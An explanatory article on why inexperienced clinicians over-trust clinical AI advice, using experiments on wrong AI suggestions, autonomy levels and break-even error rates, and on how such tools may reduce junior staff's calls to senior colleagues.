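# Over-trust in clinical AI by inexperienced staff, and the loss of human consultation

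## How clinical AI, junior staff and supervision fit together

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk or a dose. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) dates the first attempts to the 1950s and notes that ordinary hospital equipment already includes simple versions, such as heart-tracing machines that interpret their own traces and record systems that warn when two drugs may interact. Newer systems learn from large collections of patient data. Some answer questions in ordinary language, some fill in drug orders that a doctor only has to confirm, and a few may act before any clinician has agreed.

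All of this software is sometimes wrong. A clinician who knows the task well may notice an error, but an inexperienced one often can't, so hospitals have traditionally kept someone more experienced within reach. Over-trust in clinical AI can weaken this safeguard, because an inexperienced clinician may accept a wrong answer and, already having an answer, may not ask anyone else.

Errors are harder to see in learned models than in older systems, which followed written rules. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett give the example of a rule that orders a chest X-ray for any patient who has a temperature of at least 38.5 °C and coughs up green sputum. A doctor who doubts the result can read the rule and find the part that does not fit. An engineer could retrace every calculation in a learned model and still be unable to explain the result, because the features that influence it may have no name in medical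 or everyday language.

### What the software does today

Risk alerts are the most familiar form of clinical AI. Software inside the patient record calculates a patient's risk from the data already there and displays a warning when it is high, leaving most of the thinking to staff. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, including one of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evaluators recorded how often staff acted on an alert, whether they started the sepsis protocol, and how many patients died.

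Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now used in electronic health records as well. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that searches the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature before it answers. After a pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and help with documentation. Errors in these tasks can affect treatment, because a summary that leaves out last night's blood result can distort a prescription as badly as a wrong dose recommendation. Users volunteered less feedback once the assistant became routine, so the hospital had fewer chances to learn of its mistakes.

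Other systems draft the order itself. According to *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* in Becker's Hospital Review, Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans, referrals and prescriptions, including new ones. A physician then reviews and approves the orders. Epic, another large supplier of record systems, has released a feature that also queues up orders based on the conversation.

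Systems that issue orders are at an earlier stage, and the US state of Utah is piloting them. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a pilot there in which AI handles renewals of prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The plan is to delegate routine renewals to the software, but about three months after the launch a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In October 2026 the state also authorized a three-stage pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

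### Novices and the people they ask

A novice is anyone with little experience of the task at hand. This includes students, first-year doctors and new nurses, but also experienced staff working outside their field. A surgeon with twenty years' experience may be a novice at adjusting a patient's insulin, while a nurse who has worked on a diabetes ward for two years is not.

Job titles are a poor guide to experience. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,708 physicians in China. The lowest rank was "junior attending physician", and the typical physician at that rank had practised for ten years. Experience with a task also differs from experience with a tool, so a doctor may know the software well but be new to the drug. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes conflicting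 evidence: clinicians rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions, but long familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its output.

A junior clinician who is stuck normally has several people to turn to. The senior on call is a more experienced doctor, perhaps elsewhere in the hospital or at home, who can give advice, take over the decision or come in. The charge nurse runs the ward for the shift, often knows the patient better than the doctor, and can judge well which problems are worth waking someone for. A pharmacist checks drug orders for dose, interactions and suitability for the patient's kidney function, but may be available only by telephone at night. For a narrow question, the junior can request a consultation from a specialist, such as a kidney doctor, usually after speaking to her own senior. Hospitals use the word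 "escalation" for passing a problem to someone with more experience or authority.

Where a hospital has a pharmacist review every order, the review happens whatever the doctor thinks of the order. A call to the senior happens only if someone decides to make it, and a junior usually has to feel unsure first. The call helps even before the senior gives an opinion, because the junior has to describe the patient and the senior will ask for information the junior may not have looked up, such as the latest kidney result.

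### A blood thinner on the night shift

Suppose a first-year doctor is covering several wards at night. One patient needs a blood thinner to treat a clot in the leg, and the hospital's AI has produced the order, including the drug, dose and timing. The dose is right for the patient's weight and for their kidney function on admission. But their kidney function has fallen since then, and the order doesn't account for the blood test showing this, which reached the record only that evening.

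Several common blood thinners leave the body largely through the kidneys. If the kidneys are failing, the drug builds up with each full dose, and the patient may bleed seriously. A pharmacist or a kidney doctor would probably see the problem at once. A first-year doctor who has prescribed the drug only a few times, always to patients with healthy kidneys, may see nothing wrong with a full-dose order.

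*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models and specialist advice in infectious diseases, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Prescribing has been studied less than the reading of scans and traces. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation and only 26 with treatment decisions.

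### A ladder of AI autonomy

What happens to the night-shift order depends on AI autonomy, meaning how much the system may do before a person has agreed. The usual scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. Several of the upper levels differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, and six levels are enough for a hospital ward.

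| Level | What the system may do | The blood thinner on the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Display facts | The screen shows the patient's weight and kidney results, and the doctor chooses the drug and dose |
| Options | List possible courses | The screen shows several blood thinners, each with a dose |
| One recommendation | Propose a single course | The screen shows one drug at full dose, and the doctor writes the order or decides against it |
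| Action after approval | Prepare the action and wait | The order is complete but has no effect until the doctor confirms it |
| Action unless vetoed | Announce the action, then carry it out after a limited time | The order takes effect at a set time unless the doctor stops it |
| Action without review | Act with no prior check | The order goes straight to the ward, and the doctor may come across it later |

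The important break lies between action after approval and action unless vetoed. Under approval, a doctor who is busy, asleep or undecided gives no drug. Under a veto window, which is the limited time in which a person can stop an AI decision that will otherwise take effect, the same doctor gives the full dose. (Delay has its own dangers, since an untreated clot can kill.)

Liu and Liu (2026) draw much the same boundary in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. Their five levels, from lowest to highest, are informational support, advice, human-confirmed execution, bounded delegated action and adaptive autonomous management. They count authority as delegated once the system can act without someone authorizing that particular case at the time. An order that goes through because nobody objected fits that description.

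In the design Zhang and colleagues propose, the AI fills in every detail of a prescription and the physician clicks "Submit" or "Void". They call voiding a veto, but that word can mislead, because the physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. The physicians in their survey seemed to want roughly this arrangement. About 78% expected to be ready for drug-prescribing AI within five years, and 66% valued their own autonomy above an AI model's efficacy.

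One product can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for AI in kidney care, would allow software to monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, while other actions would need a clinician's confirmation or be left to a person. A product can also gain autonomy over time. For Legion, another company with a prescription-renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physician review of each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of these cases, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, with a threshold above 99%, and then review random samples monthly. The software therefore moves directly from needing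 approval before it acts to acting without prior review, with no veto window in between.

The official level may not match what happens on the ward. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from "decision substitution". If a recommendation depends on calculations too complex for any clinician to assess in the time available, the algorithm has in effect made the decision, however the vendor describes the product. By that test, a confirm button does little to guarantee that the clinician is making the decision. The first-year doctor has the authority to refuse the blood thinner, but she would need to know that kidney function matters and have a minute to check it.

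### Automation bias and over-reliance

AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, says clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, as the "final filter" before it reaches the patient. It also warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. The main reason is automation bias, a term from research on aviation and other automated work for the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

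Over-trust in clinical AI produces commission errors, where someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both. A night-shift doctor could make both errors with one click if she confirms a suggested dose that is too high and, because no kidney warning appeared, never opens the evening's blood results.

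Omission errors are easy to overlook because nothing on the screen is false. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with simulated prescribing tasks, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no decision support. Most of the errors they missed were serious. The experiment also shows why hospitals still want the software, since correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. Incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, so whether the software helps overall depends a good deal on how often it is wrong.

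Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. The term describes what happened in a particular case, whereas automation bias describes a disposition. A doctor who confirms ten correct orders without reading them has not over-relied on any of them, but she would be likely to miss an error in the eleventh. AHRQ uses another term, automation complacency, for the poor monitoring that sets in when a system is highly reliable.

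Even a careful doctor can over-trust a clinical AI. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults an AI about a patient with chest pain. The system gives a 76% likelihood of one condition, 13% of another and 11% of a group of rarer ones. She treats the most likely condition, but the patient has one of the rarer ones, for which that treatment is dangerous. Her employer had told her that the system was more accurate than the average heart specialist. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling it might feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague who had advised her by phone. They conclude that doctors in her position will predictably over-rely on the AI and that it would be wrong to call them negligent in most such cases.

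Their scenario is a thought experiment about legal blame, but the comparison with the phone call is also useful for the blood thinner case. If the AI is better on average than a first-year doctor at choosing doses, it makes sense for her to follow it habitually, but it is hard for her to recognize the one night when she should not. A senior on the phone would have helped her recognize it by asking about the kidneys.

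## Why inexperienced staff accept AI advice, and what happens when it is wrong

When the first-year doctor opens the blood thinner order, she probably already has some idea of the right dose, but a weak one, because she has little experience with the drug. The screen shows an exact figure. If that figure differs from the dose she expected, she has to guess which is wrong, and she has good reason to doubt her own.

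### Why a novice gives way

In a hypothetical example, a novice and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The novice working alone is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 86% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. The AI is right and the novice wrong in 34.4% of all cases (0.86 × 0.40), and the novice is right and the AI wrong in 8.4% (0.14 × 0.60). So when they disagree, the AI is right about 80% of the time. If a senior who is right 80% of the time alone disagrees with the AI, the AI is right 61% of the time, which is close enough to even to justify a second look.

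A novice who always defers to the AI will therefore end up with the right answer in four out of five disagreements, and in the fifth she will abandon a right answer of her own. To do better, she would have to recognize that case, which requires knowing how the AI might have gone wrong. With the blood thinner, she would need to know to look for a newer kidney result. That is much the same knowledge she would have needed to choose the dose herself, and with it her own estimate would have been stronger.

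It is also optimistic to assume that the model's mistakes and the novice's are unrelated. A model trained mostly on ordinary patients may fail on one whose condition is unusual or changing fast, and novices have often never seen such a patient. If both make the same mistake, the novice won't see a disagreement between the model's advice and their own judgment.

Novices seem to give the AI's answer more weight than qualified staff do. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand, then showed them an AI's diagnosis. The students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and the qualified radiographers 19.3%. Students were also about twice as likely to say the AI had made them reconsider without changing their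 answer.

Spotting the error is harder, and the clearest evidence on this comes from trainee radiologists in Ankara. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 of them written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate either agreed with the experts' view or was badly off, and the trainees rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Those in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, gave correct estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. Trainees in their first three years were only slightly less confident in the wrong estimates, giving them a median of 3, compared with 4 for the correct ones.

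When the AI's estimate was correct, the early-stage trainees chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases. When it was wrong, they did so in only 45.3%. The advanced trainees' results hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). In the cancer cases, where the misleading estimate was too low, the early-stage trainees' figure fell from 92% to 48%. Even when the AI was right, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct diagnostic category, although they chose the right management for 92%. Many of them apparently chose the right action without understanding the case, which leaves them little to rely on when the advice is wrong.

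Fear of blame may also lead inexperienced staff to accept AI advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The second risk probably feels greater to a junior. She can point to the software if she confirms the hospital's own order and the patient bleeds, but she has only a hunch to justify lowering the dose if the clot then travels to the lungs. Sánchez passes on the sensible advice that clinicians should record a reason for accepting or rejecting AI output other than the fact that the system produced it, but a novice may have no such reason. How strongly fear of blame affects staff on a ward is unknown, because the participants in these experiments had no patients and nothing to be blamed for.

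People also defer in this way to human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How junior clinicians used AICare

Most experiments record only the final answer. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what clinicians did on the screen. It studied AICare, a system used in hospitals in China that estimates risks such as a dialysis patient's chance of dying within a year. AICare plots the risk over the patient's visits, lists the laboratory results that contributed most, and adds a short summary from a language model. Clinicians can click through all of this to check whether the estimate makes sense. Sixteen clinicians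 in kidney medicine and obstetrics each judged five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the patient's record.

Usable screen recordings existed for nine seniors and three juniors (people with up to five years' experience). The seniors checked more, hovering over points on the risk curve to read the underlying values 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the juniors, and moving between the patient's history and the current results 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. The juniors took 75 seconds per case with AICare and 111 without it, while the seniors took 132 seconds with it and 114 without. Only the differences in checking were statistically significant.

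The juniors reported less trust in AICare than the seniors did, averaging 4.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4. A hospital that surveyed its staff about trust would therefore have worried about the wrong group. The juniors' confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5 with AICare, but the change was not statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues describe the juniors as using AICare as a scaffold to organize a large amount of data that they would have struggled to organize alone. They also warn that juniors relieved of this work may passively accept the estimate as a conclusion instead of testing it. Their accuracy figures are consistent with the warning but cannot establish it, because the juniors' scores fell by only two answers. The three juniors got 11 of 15 answers right (73.3%) without AICare and 9 of 15 (60.0%) with it, while the five seniors improved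 from 56% to 80%.

### Accuracy when the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment on experience and wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

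| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but the inexperienced readers did worse than the very experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. A head of department who looked only at cases with right suggestions would miss this gap. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to overrate the danger when the AI suggested too high a category. Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, so experience was only a partial defence.

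False alarms produced a sharper contrast between experience levels in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

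The evidence on ear infections is more mixed. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish physicians and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. For each photograph, participants chose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection, the one diagnosis that may call for antibiotics. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, each with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. A researcher had invented the probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

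Every group did worse with the AI than without it on those three photographs. Accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among medical students, from 40% to 24% among physicians with up to five years' experience, from 42% to 27% among those with six to ten years, and from 56% to 36% among those with eleven or more. The most experienced physicians had the largest drop in percentage points, but students lost the largest share of their correct answers, about half, compared with a little over a third for the most experienced physicians.

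Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group. They base this on an index that divides the correct diagnoses people abandoned after wrong advice by the correct diagnoses they kept, and they treat a score above 1 as a sign of being misled. This group scored 0.9, which means they gave up nine correct diagnoses for every ten they kept. Across all experience levels, participants had the right diagnosis before seeing a wrong suggestion 322 times, and they gave it up 174 times (54%). Some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and the photographs with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest (unaided accuracy was 41%, against 67%).

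Average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6 even as accuracy on the three misleading photographs fell from 41% to 25%. A junior who asks for help only when she feels unsure would therefore have had no new reason to ask.

Wrong advice may even leave trainees more confident than no advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that reads a child's records, underlines behaviour matching the official criteria for autism, and suggests whether the criteria are met. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees decided whether to refer four children for assessment, using the software for two of them. On a scale where 0 meant "not confident" and 2 "very confident", trainees averaged 0.70 without the software and 1.25 when it gave them a wrong suggestion. The two averages are not for the same children, so the comparison is rough.

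In that experiment, trainees who received a wrong suggestion made the right decision 0% of the time, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time. These percentages are based on only ten decisions. Trainees made four, all wrong, and trained clinicians made six, of which four were right. One child's notes still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and both trainees who saw its suggestion went along with it, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

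AI can also mislead staff by failing to flag a problem, which produces the omission errors described earlier. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from England's breast-screening service did their usual task. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked unaided and 39% when they could see the AI's marks.

### What novices gain when the advice is right

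The case for giving juniors such tools is also strong. In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 32 junior anaesthetists plan the care of patients in 20 written scenarios. They randomly assigned the juniors to work alone or with access to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Examiners who did not know which group had written each plan scored accuracy at 61.7 out of 100 for juniors working alone and 86.0 for those with AI. Sixteen senior anaesthetists, working without AI, scored 91.7. The juniors' safety scores were 70.7 without AI and 90.3 with it. The gain was largest in drug treatment and control of the circulation, where the AI closed more than 90% of the gap to the seniors. In airway management, which depends more on hands-on experience, it closed 48%.

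Those averages include five scenarios in which the researchers had planted an error in the AI's advice, such as a dose in milligrams that should have been in micrograms, a thousandfold difference. The juniors noticed 22 of the 80 errors they were shown. They caught about a third of the wrong doses, 28% of the missing contraindications (reasons why a patient must not have a treatment), and 2 of the 16 errors about how long a drug takes to act. They had all written down a plan before seeing the AI's, but having one to compare did not help much. Yang and colleagues report that seniors caught about 90% of the errors. But the seniors had no AI to consult during the test, so the two groups can hardly have faced the same task.

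Correct AI advice can help emergency doctors catch a problem they first missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, and if a doctor misses it, the patient can deteriorate within hours. In subtle cases, the doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the AI's markings, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of those instances, which would have revealed the problem. Every AI output in the study was correct, so it measured only the benefit of good advice.

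It is unclear whether novices gain more from AI advice than experts do. Yang and colleagues gave the AI only to juniors, so their trial cannot compare the two groups' gains, and seniors who already score 92 have little room to improve. In the eardrum study, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points in every group. In the X-ray study, correct advice raised students' scores by 13.0 points and qualified radiographers' by 14.7. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less, but the results were inconsistent. Together, these experiments suggest that inexperience affects performance more consistently when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

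### The break-even error rate

A short calculation gives the error rate at which an AI stops helping. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let *g* be the gain from right advice, in percentage points of accuracy, and *h* the loss from wrong advice. Both compare the clinician's accuracy with unaided work on the same cases. Over many cases the average change in accuracy is:

(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

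The AI helps as long as this is above zero. At the break-even point the two terms are equal, so *g* = *e* × (*g* + *h*), and the break-even error rate is:

*e*∗ = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

Suppose right advice raises a novice's accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The AI then improves her accuracy overall only if it is wrong in less than 33% of cases (20/60). For a senior who gains 7 points from right advice and loses 10 from wrong advice, the limit is 41% (7/17). If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the novice's accuracy rises by 14 points and the senior's by about 5. If it is wrong in 35% of cases, the novice's accuracy falls by 1 point, while the senior's still rises by about 1.

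So the novice loses the benefit sooner than the senior as the AI gets worse, but in this example she gains more than the senior whenever the AI is wrong in fewer than about 30% of cases. A hospital with a reasonably accurate AI would therefore see the largest average improvement among the staff least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

Figures for *g* and *h* are scarce because many experiments leave out the unaided condition. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is roughly *g* + *h*, assuming both sets of mammograms were equally hard. The break-even rate would be 33% if 20 of those points were gain and 67% if 40 were. The eardrum and X-ray studies did measure unaided accuracy, and their results give the following rates.

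| Group | Gain from right advice (points) | Loss from wrong advice (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrums: medical students | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| Eardrums: up to 5 years' experience | 17 | 16 | 52% |
| Eardrums: 6–10 years | 16 | 15 | 52% |
| Eardrums: 11 years or more | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| X-rays: student radiographers | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |
| X-rays: qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% |

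The AI was wrong on 14% of the eardrum photographs and 43% of the X-ray examinations. Both rates are below break-even for every group, and accuracy rose in every group. The eardrum figures show no consistent effect of experience, while the X-ray figures are clearly better for the qualified staff. These rates are all imprecise because the losses in the eardrum study come from only three photographs, and each participant in the X-ray study saw only three examinations.

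The X-ray result is perhaps the more surprising. An AI that was wrong almost half the time still improved students' accuracy on average, mainly because students working alone were right only about 50% of the time. On a task where unaided novices do better, right advice would help less and wrong advice would hurt more, so the break-even error rate would probably be lower.

### Why a good average can hide severe harm

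An AI with a low overall error rate can still be wrong often for one group of patients. Suppose one patient in 20 has falling kidney function, and the dosing software is wrong for 50% of these patients and 2% of patients with stable kidneys. Its overall error rate is then 4.4%, far below the novice's break-even rate of 33%. With the same illustrative gain and loss as before, her accuracy drops by 10 points among patients with falling kidney function but rises by about 17 points across all patients, so auditors looking at the whole ward would judge the software a success.

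Something similar happened in the X-ray study. With AI, the students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on examinations that contained an abnormality. The overall improvement came from normal X-rays, on which they raised fewer false alarms. Qualified radiographers, by contrast, gained 16.4 points on abnormal examinations and almost none on normal ones.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose each error the AI prevents, such as a slightly low dose that somebody would have corrected after the next blood test, would have done one unit of harm, and each error it causes, such as one that leads to a major bleed, does ten. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, it prevents 18 errors per 100 decisions by the novice and causes 4, so her accuracy rises by 14 points. But it prevents 18 units of harm and causes 40. Measured by harm,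 her break-even rate is 20/(20 + 400), or just under 5%.

These weights are invented, and for other tasks they could be reversed. If right advice prevents a missed pneumothorax and wrong advice leads only to an unnecessary scan, the break-even rate rises well above 33%. A hospital would have to work out the weights separately for each task and, for blood thinners, count clots as well as bleeds.

Even examiners can overlook rare severe errors. The junior anaesthetists with AI averaged 91.5 out of 100 on the five drug scenarios, close to the seniors' 93.5. Yet two of those scenarios contained a planted dosing error, which the juniors missed 21 times out of 32, or in about a quarter of all their drug answers. Their scores stayed high either because they left the wrong dose out of their final plans without mentioning it, or because the examiners hardly penalized it. In a real patient, a thousandfold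 overdose of an anaesthetic drug could be fatal.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments judged photographs, scans or written cases, often under artificial conditions. The doctors and students in the eardrum study had 30 seconds per photograph and could not examine the child. Nearly half of the participants in the X-ray study looked at the images on a mobile phone. On a ward, a first-year doctor can go to the bedside, repeat a blood test or reread the notes, although on a busy night she may do none of these.

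In several of the studies, researchers made up the AI's advice and so chose how plausible its errors looked. Real systems may make errors that are easier or much harder to spot. The advice was also wrong unusually often, in 30% of the main set of mammograms, 25% of the anaesthesia scenarios and half of the written breast cases. Sánchez notes that the rate in the mammography experiment far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, so the results show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

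It is unclear which way the frequent AI errors in these experiments bias the results. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, and in the X-ray study the students' trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 over just three examinations. A system that is wrong once in 200 orders gives a junior clinician far fewer chances to harm anyone, but she may stop checking after months of correct orders. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that effect.

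Participants in these studies also had to decide without a colleague. The clinicians in the autism study could use outside sources and did so in 8 of 84 decisions, consulting reference works, a search engine or ChatGPT. On a ward, a call to a senior or a pharmacist would have stopped some of these wrong answers from reaching a patient. But the juniors who accepted wrong advice rarely felt less sure of themselves, so many might not have called.

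## Why a junior clinician may stop asking colleagues

A first-year doctor looking at the blood thinner order has to decide whether to confirm the dose. She also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether to phone the on-call senior first.

In a simple model, the junior clinician decides separately whether to call a senior. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the order is wrong, *b* the benefit of calling if it is wrong, assuming the senior would spot the error, and *c* the burden of calling, which includes her time, the senior's broken sleep and her embarrassment. She calls when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. If she values preventing a wrong dose at ten times the burden of a call, she will call whenever she puts the chance of an error above 10%.

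If she were choosing the dose alone, she might put the chance of a wrong dose at 20%, and she would call. With the AI's order on the screen, she relies on the software's record instead. The dosing software in the earlier example was wrong for 4.4% of all patients but for 50% of those with falling kidney function. If she knows only the overall figure, she won't call, even though this patient's kidney function is falling. Friendlier seniors might not change her mind. If they halved the burden of calling, her threshold would drop to 5%, which is still above 4.4%.

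Junior clinicians don't work through this calculation during a night shift, but it shows how they could call seniors less often even if the seniors are as approachable as before.

### What a call costs a trainee

Trainees were reluctant to call long before chatbots existed. According to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn on the job, they worry about losing trust, independence and reputation if they ask for help inappropriately, and may be especially reluctant at night. Seniors discourage calls by complaining about earlier ones or mentioning how busy they are. These pressures may matter only when the need for help isn't clear-cut, as when an order looks plausible but is wrong.

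Concern about professional standing is a large part of why a junior clinician may stop asking colleagues. *Preserving Professional Credibility*, named for this concern, examined what influences a trainee's decision to ask a supervisor for support, through 216 hours of observing hospital teaching teams followed by 36 interviews that used filmed scenarios. Junior residents (doctors in postgraduate training) in *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* feared that they could lose a place in specialty training by asking, and some had known supervisors to gossip about residents' performance.

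Juniors may also overestimate how much they annoy people. In *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, a study of a training scheme for children's doctors, some residents hesitated to ask busy seniors for feedback because they did not want to burden them. All the supervisors rejected this concern and said they wanted residents to approach them more often. Waking a senior is harder than asking for feedback during the day, but a senior who says plainly at the start of a shift "ring me about any change in kidney function" probably makes it easier to call.

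### When the screen already has an answer

The best evidence that AI makes people feel less need for help comes from office workers. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in the United States to imagine working on tasks due that day. Each person read about ten scenarios, most of them with AI and one or two without, and rated how far they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Their willingness was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale in the scenarios with AI.

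The drop varied by task. It was 0.41 points for brainstorming and 0.26 for feedback on the work itself, the task closest to having someone check a drug order. The drops for looking up facts and seeking reassurance were smaller and not statistically significant. One participant would still have valued a colleague's help but would "need it less".

Whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it made no clear difference. If the same is true in hospitals, software that only advises could displace as many calls to colleagues as software that writes the whole order.

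These were small changes in what people said they would do. Chow and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI at work several times a week and did not distrust it. The colleague in each scenario was a peer. A senior doctor has more to offer than a peer but is more intimidating to ask, so the effect on a ward could be smaller or larger.

The experiment also suggests that AI can make it harder to ask for help. Participants were 0.31 points less willing to seek help when they imagined using AI privately than when colleagues could see the AI conversation. Some explained that a visible conversation would save them from describing the problem from scratch and show that they had already tried. A junior who has consulted a chatbot alone may have to admit both that she needs help and that she used the chatbot. She may also feel that she should have managed without help because she had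 the tool.

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) describes a small Finnish trial in which 41 final-year students worked through 18 simulated injury cases in eight teams. Four of the teams, chosen at random, had ChatGPT on a laptop. Researchers observed that these teams talked less. They often turned to the laptop or read its output in silence, and they deferred to its answers without much discussion. The instructors gave all four teams without ChatGPT 5 out of 5 for teamwork, while the teams with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5.

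With only eight teams, that difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.08), and the instructors could see who had the laptop. But it is striking because these students could easily ask their classmates, who were standing beside the same mannequin. If the drop in discussion was real, embarrassment and interrupted sleep can hardly explain it, and the students more likely felt less need to ask.

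All four ChatGPT teams gave wrong answers in three of the cases. Every team without ChatGPT correctly answered one of these, about when a patient with a chest drain needs surgery to open the chest. On another question, about the anatomy of the lower leg, all the ChatGPT teams were right and only half of the others were. The students used a small, older model in Finnish. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes, which would give a team even less reason to talk.

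### Whether trainees already use AI in place of seniors

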